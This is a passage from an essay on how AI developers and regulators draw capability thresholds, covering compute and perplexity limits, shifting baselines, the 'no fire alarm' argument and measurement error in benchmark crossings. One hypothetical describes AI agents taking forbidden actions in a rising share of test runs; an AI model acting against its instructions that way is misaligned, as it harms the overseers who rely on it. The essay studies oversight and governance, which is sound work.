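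Tenenbaum and Raffman don't think this solves the puzzle. They imagine Barry, who has chronic back pain as bad as one of the settings on the dial. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. It would be odd to refuse, but the arithmetic implies that he should if his pain matches setting 250. Tenenbaum and Raffman want a theory that lets people accept a single offer like this but still requires them to stop somewhere in a long series.

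They also consider a smoker for whom each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer, so every decision to smoke is identical to the last. Standard theory then seems to allow only two consistent policies, smoking every cigarette or smoking none, although smoking a few and then quitting seems reasonable. Similarly, if each AI release carried an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 50 releases would be nearly 40%, even though the fiftieth release would be no riskier than the first.

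The graded reply is probably stronger for AI than for pain. A more capable model can usually do more harm, so the expected harm from a further step tends to rise, and somebody could in principle compare it with the benefit. But nobody has the equivalent of the $200 figure, and a developer about to release a model is badly placed to guess it.

### Why keep to the line?

Quinn's own solution is for the self-torturer to choose a reasonable stopping point before she begins and then keep to it. White (2017) describes this plan-based approach as the most common one.

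Choosing a stopping point is easier than keeping to it. She can compare only settings that feel clearly different, such as 0, 100, 200 and 300, and pick the best. If she picks 200, another turn will still pay $100,000 when she gets there, and she still won't feel the difference. On the usual view of rationality, she shouldn't pass up an option she prefers, all things considered, and she would prefer stopping at 201 to stopping at 200. It isn't obvious why a decision she made weeks ago should count against that preference.

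The best practical answer is that the argument for turning the dial from 200 to 201 will be just as good for going from 201 to 202, and she knows it. If it persuades her now, she has little reason to expect that it won't persuade her again. She is therefore choosing between a plan she keeps and a plan she abandons whenever she hears this argument. A sceptic can object that she might turn the dial once more and then stop for good. This is possible, so the answer depends on how reliable she is as well as on logic. Companies with investors and competitors are not obviously more reliable than she is.

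Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that going on better satisfies the self-torturer's preferences at every step, but argues that it can still be wrong because it fails some other requirement. Tenenbaum and Raffman instead compare her aim of avoiding agony to writing a book, which they call a *vague project* because it has no definite moment of completion. Skipping any one of the many hours of work won't prevent the writer from finishing, and there is often something more pleasant to do, but a writer who always does the more pleasant thing never finishes the book. On their view, people must do enough over the whole project to achieve their ends, though they don't have to work in any particular hour. Likewise, the self-torturer must stop while the pain is tolerable, but there may be no single turn at which she made a mistake.

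This convincingly describes how people go wrong, but it isn't much use as an instruction, because a company told to "stop somewhere before it is too late" can excuse each further release. The theory is also disputed. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that vague projects cannot justify changing the theory of rational choice if they are merely examples of the heap paradox. White considers both the plan-based approach and Tenenbaum and Raffman's account incomplete.

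A developer can keep to a plan and still respond to new information. When it reaches the line, it might discover that its model lacks the skill it was worried about, or that a cheaper safeguard works just as well, and either would be a good reason to move the line. The small difference between one model and the next is not a good reason, because everyone already knew about it when they drew the line.

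In 2006, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou applied Quinn's puzzle to environmental damage. She argued that even a completely united community could ruin its environment, although people often explain pollution as a conflict of interests in which each polluter gains and everyone else is harmed. One more day of pollution makes no noticeable difference and brings a real benefit, so the community would prefer to allow it, and it would prefer the same the next day. If Andreou is right, a single AI developer with no rivals could also go too far. An agreement to end the race between companies, which people tend to blame for the difficulty of stopping, therefore wouldn't be enough unless it also set a stopping point.

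### "Arbitrary within a range" is not "unjustified"

Suppose a line below 155 would restrict models that are clearly harmless, and a line above 165 would leave too little time to get the safeguards ready. Someone picks 160. There are good reasons for the line to be between 155 and 165. There is no good reason to choose 160 over 161, but none is needed. To show that the line is unjustified, a critic would have to show that it lies outside the range or that having no line would be better. In practice, having no line means carrying on, so it isn't a neutral option.

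Another reason to choose the line early is that an arbitrary choice is fairly harmless when nobody can tell whom it will favour. A company that already knows its new model scores 160.5 will prefer a line at 161, just above that score.

Legislators often draw arbitrary lines, such as the voting age. People don't suddenly become mature enough to vote when they turn 18, and some are mature enough at 15. The state could examine everyone individually, but that would cost a lot and give the examiners power over who gets to vote. An age limit is a cruder test of maturity, but anyone can check whether a person meets it.

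From 1995, Montana's daytime speed law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and prudent". The state's Supreme Court struck the rule down as too vague in 1998, in the case of a man stopped at 85 miles an hour. The officer who stopped him thought 85 was too fast but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. The legislature then set a limit of 75 miles an hour. Driving did not become deadly at 76, but drivers now knew what the law required. A company's promise to act "when models become dangerous" is vague in the same way as Montana's old law.

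Oliver Wendell Holmes, a US Supreme Court justice, gave the classic defence of such lines in a 1928 dissent. The case concerned a Kentucky tax on recording mortgages, which applied only to loans that ran for more than five years. Holmes wrote that a line between any two extremes looks arbitrary if one ignores the need for it, and might almost as well be a little to one side. Because a line has to be drawn somewhere, he argued, courts should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". The majority struck down the tax. Even when a line is needed, a particular choice can be unreasonable, and judges can disagree about whether it is.

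### Lines that others can recognise

When several parties have to keep to the same line, some points are also preferable because they are easier to coordinate on. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate beforehand. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon. Neither was inherently better than other places and times, but each person could expect the other to think of it. Schelling called such solutions *focal points* in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

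He used the idea to explain why enemies sometimes keep a war limited without any formal agreement. They stop at rivers or borders, or avoid a whole class of weapon. A rule of "no gas" is easy to recognise, whereas "only a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Many former smokers allow themselves no cigarettes for the same reason, although one a month would do little harm.

This is another reason to keep to the line. If everyone recognises a point and somebody crosses it, nobody knows where the next stopping place is. Losing the shared expectation of where to stop can do a lot of damage even if the step itself was harmless. A focal point can still be in the wrong place, so it makes sense to work out the acceptable range first and then look for the most recognisable point inside it. On the ECI, 150 or 160 would be better than 157.3.

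### How the compute lines have aged

The clearest examples in AI law are thresholds for training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority to inspect efforts above some capability or compute threshold, but did not name a number. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test for serious risks and report incidents. Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same figure of 10²⁶.

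Developers can estimate the total training compute before training starts, commonly by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That put it above the European line and below the American one.

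Nothing special happens to a model at either line. The European line was low enough to cover GPT-4, which outside researchers estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the American line was high enough to exclude existing models and apply to the next generation. Lawmakers chose powers of ten because people count in tens. If we counted in eights, the European line might have been 8²⁸, nearly twice as high, and the law would have worked about as well.

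The lines have become outdated in two ways. Developers now spend much more on training, so lines that once covered a handful of models now cover many. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers also need less compute for the same result. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European line. The lines also reflect little of the computing power a model uses to answer a question, which gives reasoning models much of their ability.

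Whether these lines are still reasonable depends on their purpose. They are tolerable for deciding who has to report to a regulator, because a mistake leads to some paperwork and the companies with the largest models are mostly the ones regulators want to hear from. They would be poor lines for stopping development. The European law partly allows for mistakes. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite the compute, and the European Commission can designate models below the line or move the line.

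### OpenAI's proposal for successive limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token in a text that it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens,

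log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last term is for token *N*. Lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the log-perplexities that Pachocki linked to particular abilities. The middle column converts them, assuming natural logarithms.

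| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 makes good use of step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.23 | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | a model begins to answer long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further new abilities expected, but nobody knows which |

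Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. He wanted an industry standard with a first limit and eventually a framework for further limits.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose that society limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a system with the right goals could slip out of human control. These limits could rise over time. They also want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They would prefer to base the thresholds on perplexity,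 "alongside other evaluations", and say the test for passing the first one should focus on how well people can monitor the models. The essay gives no numerical values. In a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces, Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in efficiency. A METR employee, speaking personally, made this point in a comment that appears in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), another post by Zvi Mowshowitz. But perplexity measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, yet OpenAI's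 models gained nearly 24 ECI points between GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 might therefore not have triggered action while reasoning models arrived. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and says that perplexity cannot fall below some unknown floor. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would not mark equal gains in capability.

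It is also unclear whether competitors could recognise the same line. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores are not directly comparable. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, a log-perplexity of 0.90 for the first is equivalent to 1.00 for the second. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A round number such as 0.70 would be a good focal point only if everyone measured it the same way, for instance per character of a shared text that nobody had trained on.

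Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, so any value in this range will be arbitrary to some extent. That alone is no reason to reject the proposal. Its most useful feature is that a developer would have to meet a condition before going further, and arguing that the next model is only slightly better would not satisfy it. This is close to Quinn's solution with an added rule for when to continue, but that rule is still missing. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. If developers agree on a limit but leave those questions open, each will decide for itself, on reaching the limit, whether its monitoring is good enough to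 continue.

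## Whether people stop noticing gradual change

By the time a developer reaches a limit it set for itself, it has usually watched capability rise towards that limit for months or years. Many people worry that this makes the limit feel less serious than it did at the start. They compare the developer to a frog that would jump out of hot water but stays in slowly heating water until it dies.

Frogs generally leave water that is heated slowly, but evidence about whether people notice gradual change has to come from studies of people. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz heated frogs slowly and found that those whose brains he had removed stayed in the water, while intact frogs tried to get out. A few later experimenters reported that intact frogs would stay if the heating was slow enough. Modern zoologists who warm frogs gradually to find the highest temperature the animals can bear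 see them become more and more active and try to escape.

### Four explanations for one calm meeting

Suppose a developer tests how often its AI agents take actions that their instructions forbid. The first model does so in 1% of test runs, and the company calls an emergency meeting. Two years later the figure is 5%, and nobody objects when someone reads it out at a routine meeting. There are at least four possible explanations.

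The first is *habituation*, the weakening response to small, repeated steps. People who move next to a railway soon stop noticing the trains. The staff may have read so many reports of forbidden actions that another one no longer feels urgent.

A *shifting baseline* means that people have changed what they compare the present with. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote that each generation of his colleagues judged the decline of fish stocks against the stocks at the start of their own careers, so they overlooked losses that had taken several generations. The staff may be comparing 5% with the previous model's 4.5%. A rise from 1% to 5% would still alarm them, but nobody has compared those two numbers. People may judge technology in this way too. *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)* describes an experiment by Smiley and Fisher in which participants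 read about an obscure material called aerogel. They rated it more positively if they believed it was invented before they were born.

*Normalisation of deviance* is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for what happened at NASA before a rubber seal in a booster rocket failed and the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found seal damage that the design did not allow for, but those flights had all returned safely, and the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In the AI example, everyone at the company might know how often the AI takes forbidden actions, but the company could still write into its rules that a rate of up to 5% is normal, because none of those actions has hurt anyone so far.

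Finally, the staff may have good reason to be calm. Perhaps they investigated and found that most of the forbidden actions came from contradictory instructions in the newer tests. A sensible organisation should change its mind on evidence like this, but from outside it can look the same as the other three.

### How quickly strange weather becomes ordinary

The best evidence on shifting baselines in a large population comes from *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019), a study of 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted the posts that mentioned the weather in each county and week, and compared that week's temperature with the 1981–1990 average for the same place and time of year. Because some places had warmed or cooled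 much more than others since then, the researchers could check whether people who had recently lived through unusual temperatures still commented on them.

At first, unusual cold in cold weather and unusual heat in hot, humid weather both led to more posts. After about five years of the same unusual cold, the extra posts had disappeared. Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, although that estimate is less precise. People seemed to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years.

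People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted, for example by buying air conditioners. To check this, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. The unusual temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years, long after people had stopped commenting on them. This suggests that people had changed their expectations without becoming any more comfortable.

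The arithmetic of a shifting baseline explains why a steady trend is so easy to miss. In the study's model, the temperature that people expect in year *y* is a weighted average of earlier temperatures *T*:

expected temperature = *w*₂*T*(*y* − 2) + *w*₃*T*(*y* − 3) + … + *w*₈*T*(*y* − 8)

where the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose a town warms by 0.05 degrees a year and all seven weights are equal. People are then comparing the present with the weather of five years ago, on average, so the town seems 0.25 degrees too warm. It will seem exactly 0.25 degrees too warm every year from then on. After 80 years the town is 4 degrees hotter, and people are no more surprised than they were at the start. When the researchers applied their own weights to a high-emissions forecast for this century, the weather felt cooler than expected in 26% of years.

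The same arithmetic applies to AI. If the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by 14 points a year, someone who compares each new model with the best one from six months earlier will always see a gain of about 7 points. Someone who compares it with GPT-4 would have seen a gain of 24 points in August 2025 and 36 in June 2026. Someone with a shifting baseline can still notice progress speeding up, because the six-month gain grows, but has no sense of the total gain.

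The study has limits as evidence about AI. Posts show what people think is worth saying, and someone can worry about a hot summer without mentioning it online. Unlike the average Twitter user, a company keeps records and employs people to read them. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and they think people may be slower to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

### Lakes and thermometers

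People may notice a gradual trend more if it is shown as a series of yes-or-no events instead of a smooth curve. Liu, Snell and colleagues tested this in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, published in 2025 as *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. They showed 799 participants graphs about a fictional town known for ice skating. Half saw the town's average winter temperature over 80 years, and the others saw whether the lake had frozen each winter. The researchers made the graphs in pairs, so that both followed the trend over time equally closely.

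Participants who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, against 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The difference is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of this size. The lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the effect. With records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

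In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people whether the data contained a sudden shift. None of the graphs contained one, but 73% of people who saw the lake data thought they saw one, compared with 56% of people who saw temperatures. A statistical model for detecting sudden shifts tended to make the same mistake. When temperatures drift upwards, much of the drift can be modelled as ordinary variation between winters. A yes-or-no record of freezing has no separate measure of variation, so a cluster of unfrozen winters near the end looks like an abrupt change in the chance of freezing.

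Part of the effect may be emotional. When the trend was unclear, people reacted more to "froze" and "did not freeze" than to the same data with labels about 29 degrees Fahrenheit, but the labels made little difference when the trend was clear. A bigger limitation is that participants saw 80 years of data in about two minutes. Nobody knows whether people who lived beside the lake would get used to open water as quickly as they get used to warm weather.

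METR's time horizon is a continuous measure, like temperature. To get a yes-or-no measure, like whether a lake froze, an independent body could choose a specific job that takes an expert three days, give it to the leading model every quarter and announce whether the model completed it. A single attempt would depend too much on luck, so the rule might require at least eight successes in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 90% would pass 93% of the time.

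A yes-or-no result would probably get more attention than another point on a curve, but partly because it would mislead people. They would see the first "yes" as a breakthrough even if the success rate had been climbing for two years. It would be more honest to publish the success rate as well, and to say in advance that the pass mark is a choice. Liu and colleagues similarly end by advising people to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions instead of warning the frog that the water is getting warmer.

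AI has already had many such events, and they had less effect than people expected. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that many people once thought would show that AGI was near, including winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI systems have since done all of these, but few people took any of them as a sign that AGI was imminent. No one had agreed beforehand on what the feats would mean or what anyone would have to do in response.

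### No fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (October 2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that no future event will settle the matter either. He points out that most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door. Yet people who sit and look at smoke will get up for an alarm. He thinks this is because an alarm creates *common knowledge*: everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for leaving.

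He expects AI to produce many warning signs but no alarm, because people will be able to dispute every sign. Even leading experts have misjudged how close a technology was. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Most people know less than the leading project does, so they will realize even later that a technology is close. In a passage quoted in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), he says the remaining options are to act despite the uncertainty or to wait "until it's too late to help much".

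The argument relies on a well-known experiment in which Latane and Darley (1968, *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*) had students fill in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke came in through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only three of eight groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

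The researchers also put students, one at a time, in the room with two actors who ignored the smoke. Only one of the ten students (10%) reported it, according to Alex (2008), in *The Smoke-Filled Room*, a blog post that quotes the researchers' account. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on with the questionnaire. With so few students, the true rate could be as high as about 45%, which is still well below 75%.

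Later research limits how far this result extends. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies and sometimes reversed. It also describes a study of security-camera footage from three countries, in which a bystander intervened in nine out of ten public fights and assaults. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* says more cautiously that danger weakened the effect in the meta-analytic evidence. A gradual rise in AI capability is more like unexplained smoke than a street fight, so the original experiment is probably the better comparison.

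### Failing to notice, or waiting for someone else

Yudkowsky claims that people see the sign and half suspect what it means, but nobody wants to react first. The boiling-frog story implies instead that people don't notice the change at all. The smoke experiment doesn't support that idea, since the smoke also built up gradually and three-quarters of the students who sat alone reported it.

A possibility in between is that other people's calm changes how each person interprets the sign. Latane and Darley preferred this explanation. Grace (2021), in a reply to Yudkowsky, quotes their interviews with the students who had stayed put. All of them said they had decided there wasn't a fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. They also said they had hardly noticed how the others reacted. People may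 not know or admit why they did nothing, so the interviews don't rule out embarrassment. But embarrassment can't easily explain an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people responded less to an emergency when others knew about it too, even though the others couldn't see what they did.

For AI, asking people in private should help to distinguish these explanations. People who are hiding their fears will express more concern in an anonymous survey than in public debate, while people who have been reassured by others' calm will sound calm in both. Machine-learning researchers have noticed the danger, since Grace notes that the median researcher surveyed put the chance of AI destroying the world, or something equally bad, at 5%.

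Grace disagrees with Yudkowsky about alarms. In a filmed repeat of the experiment, a real fire alarm also rang, and people who were with others still stayed in their seats. She suspects that alarms work mostly by waking people or because an authority, such as a university, requires everyone to leave. Societies have also often acted without an alarm. Many countries restricted ozone-damaging chemicals after concern built up among scientists, and biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to limit their own genetic experiments after a few of them raised doubts. She thinks people usually respond to danger by testing one another's reactions, becoming a little more openly worried each time the last remark is well received.

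Even an unmistakable event may not settle what to do. Grace points out that Japan had not surrendered three days after the bombing of Hiroshima. A trigger, unlike a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense, comes with a response decided in advance.

### What people have thought about AI

The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said they were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It had jumped to 52% by August 2023, and was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

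The jump in concern came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Capability did not jump in the same way, but millions of people could suddenly try the technology. Over the next two years, capability kept rising while the share of people who were mainly concerned did not. A shifting baseline would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the survey question is about daily life rather than catastrophe, and people who were already more concerned than excited could not report that they had become more worried.

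Experts also brought their forecasts forward after ChatGPT's release. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. So the researchers noticed the progress, but their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2023, as it had been in 2016 and 2022.

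These answers are sensitive to wording. Yudkowsky recalls that the survey of researchers who had presented at two conferences in 2015 split its respondents at random. One group expected an even chance of machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply within 44 years. The other group was asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, and answered 121 years. A change of thirteen years between two surveys with the same wording is still informative, but neither date deserves much trust.

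Alarm has also clearly risen while progress continued smoothly. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection when they warn the public about risks. In 2026 OpenAI's own leaders proposed limits on capability, although the ECI frontier had been rising in a straight line for two years. They did so even though a company that sells AI has strong reasons to get used to its progress. The strict version of the frog story, in which gradual change makes alarm impossible, is therefore wrong.

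It is harder to say whether the trend or particular events caused this alarm. The pause letter appeared about a week after GPT-4. Pachocki's case for limits rested instead on a smooth curve and the abilities that had appeared along it, though we can't tell from a published argument what prompted it. If the trend were the cause, concern should grow steadily between events, whereas if events were the cause, it should jump after each one and then level off or fade. The Pew figures look more like the second pattern. Accidents may have a stronger effect than product launches, just as Moore and colleagues suspect that storms and floods have a stronger effect than warm weeks.

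If people stop noticing gradual change, relying on public alarm means relying on incidents, which don't reliably happen when capability becomes dangerous. An early incident might lead to expensive safeguards for a model that doesn't need them. If capability passes the danger point without an incident, people might not act until the harm is done.

### Was the reason available before?

People often move a line as they approach it, which critics call moving the goalposts. For example, when a computer does something that used to count as intelligent, people tend to stop calling it intelligence, and AI enthusiasts complain that this is unfair. Yudkowsky defends the change, arguing that the first impressive tasks computers manage will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it showed a little progress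 in AI, but mainly it showed that a program could play chess superbly with methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, was different because its methods were more general.

Only new information justifies moving a line, so a useful test of a change is whether the reason for it was available when people drew the line. Suppose a company promised extra safeguards for any model that could complete a certain laboratory-planning exercise. A model completes it, and the company proposes a harder exercise. If experiments have since shown that people who pass the exercise still can't do the laboratory work, the company has new information. If it argues that the exercise covers only planning, it could have said so at the start. That reason may be correct, but the company accepted the exercise before the result required it to do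 anything, and it needs to explain why it is raising the flaw only now.

The Deep Blue case is mixed. People were right to stop treating chess as a test of general intelligence, but they should have done so before the match. Chess programs had relied on searching through huge numbers of moves for decades, and their ratings had climbed steadily, so anyone who still believed in the test in 1996 could have known better.

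The test is easy to cheat. A company that wants to release a model can usually find something new to say about it, and may look only for evidence that favours release. It therefore helps to look at the whole record of changes. If a company's lines were as likely to be too high as too low, its corrections should go both ways, and the chance of six changes in a row all loosening the rules would be one in 64. An innocent explanation for such a run is that the company deliberately set its first lines low and so expected to raise them more often than lower them. To rely on that explanation, it should have written down at the start how much extra caution it was adding. The same questions apply when a company retires an evaluation that models have passed.

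### Possible remedies

The remedy for a shifting baseline is to compare every new model with one from a fixed date, such as the day the company adopted its policy. A release report would then show that the model is 2 points ahead of the last one and 36 ahead of GPT-4. The scores have to come from the same version of the index. For dangerous skills, a developer would also have to keep the old model running, or at least keep its answers, because tests change and old scores soon stop being comparable. The method takes little effort, but it doesn't help against normalisation of deviance, because NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals even though they knew the seals were supposed to come back undamaged.

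Written reasons are a better protection there. Before moving a threshold, the company would record the new evidence, when it became available, and what finding would have led it to tighten the rule instead. Someone who did not work on the model, and preferably has not followed every step of the increase, should read the record. This will not stop managers who are determined to move the threshold, but it lets outsiders, and the same managers a year later, apply the test above.

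To solve the social problem, people need to commit early to how they will respond. Grace gives the example of someone who says they aren't too worried about the smoke but will go outside if the alarm sounds. When it does, they can leave without seeming frightened, because they are only doing what they said. She also suggests having the rules written by people who are far from the emergency and have no fear to hide. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay proposed asking researchers in advance what would count as their own fire alarm, and another added that they should say how much warning it would give. The amount of warning matters most for a trigger, because even an alarm that everyone believes is no use if the warning is shorter than the lead time.

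People can also get used to alarms. Grace recalls leaving an Oxford dormitory so many times in quick succession that she was hardly worried about fire by the end. If a company set a cut point so low that every other release triggered an alarm, its staff would become less worried in the same way, particularly if each alarm ended with a finding that nothing was wrong.

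## How measurement error blurs the date of a crossing

Because of measurement error, even an alert organisation can only narrow the date when capability passed a cut point to a range, called the *crossing window*. On the best-known measures of AI capability, this window lasts from about six months to more than a year, and developers release several record-setting models in that time.

### From an error bar to a range of dates

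Suppose capability rises by *s* points a year, and a test shows that a new model's true score lies between *L* and *U*. The cut point is *c*. If the true score is *U*, the trend reached *c* (*U* − *c*)/*s* years ago. If the true score is *L*, the trend reached *c* only (*L* − *c*)/*s* years ago, where a negative number means that the crossing is still to come. The gap between the two dates is

crossing window = (*U* − *L*) / *s*

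The cut point has dropped out of the formula, so moving the line doesn't make the window any narrower.

METR's time horizon grows by doubling, so here the calculation has to count doublings instead of points. Going from *L* to *U* takes log₂(*U*/*L*) doublings of *D* months each:

crossing window = *D* × log₂(*U*/*L*)

METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The top of the interval is 4.3 times the bottom, or 2.1 doublings. At four months per doubling, a round figure close to recent estimates, the interval covers about 8 months of progress. With a cut point of exactly 320 minutes, the trend could have crossed it at any time from almost five months before Claude Opus 4.5 came out to more than three and a half months after.

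| Model | 95% interval | Doublings | Crossing window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 74–201 minutes | 1.4 | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older tasks | 110–1,268 minutes | 3.5 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, newer tasks | 170–729 minutes | 2.1 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5–66 hours | 3.7 | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5–55 hours | 2.7 | 11 months |

Better tests can narrow the window. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and Claude Opus 4.5's window shrank from 14 months to 8. The gain didn't last. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the new set, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. He quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

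The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives an interval for Claude Mythos Preview that is narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, but that doesn't mean METR knew more about the newer model. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so upper limits of 55 and 66 hours come from extending a fitted curve past the last data point.

Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, has a window of similar width. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model at 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0. If the AECI rises by about 14 points a year, as Epoch's public index does, the interval's 10.8-point width equals a little over nine months of progress.

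Suppose Anthropic had set a trigger at 160 on this scale. Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7, and Claude Mythos 5.1 came next at 162.0. Claude Opus 5 was the first model with an estimate above 160, but 160 lies inside all three intervals, so the data could not show whether any of the three had crossed the trigger.

A faster pace would narrow this window. In the November 2026 report that Zvi quotes, METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. If the earlier pace was about 14 points a year, a rise of 10.8 points would now take about five months.

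### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the pace of progress as known, but METR's figures for the doubling time are 196 days over the whole record, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These give Claude Opus 4.5 a window of 13.5, 9 or 6 months respectively.

It also treats every date in the window as equally plausible, although dates near the middle are more likely. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is an even chance that the crossing fell within a span of about three months, not eight. That may be precise enough for a historian, but someone building safeguards also has to worry about the unlikely case in which the crossing came early.

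The most serious omission is error that all models share. METR uses the same tasks and the same human completion times for every model, so testing more models doesn't average out errors in those times, as it would if each reading's error were independent. METR measured how long people take for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others. If those estimates are too high, every strong model's horizon is too high.

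The error that remains after averaging *n* readings is

√(shared² + separate²/*n*)

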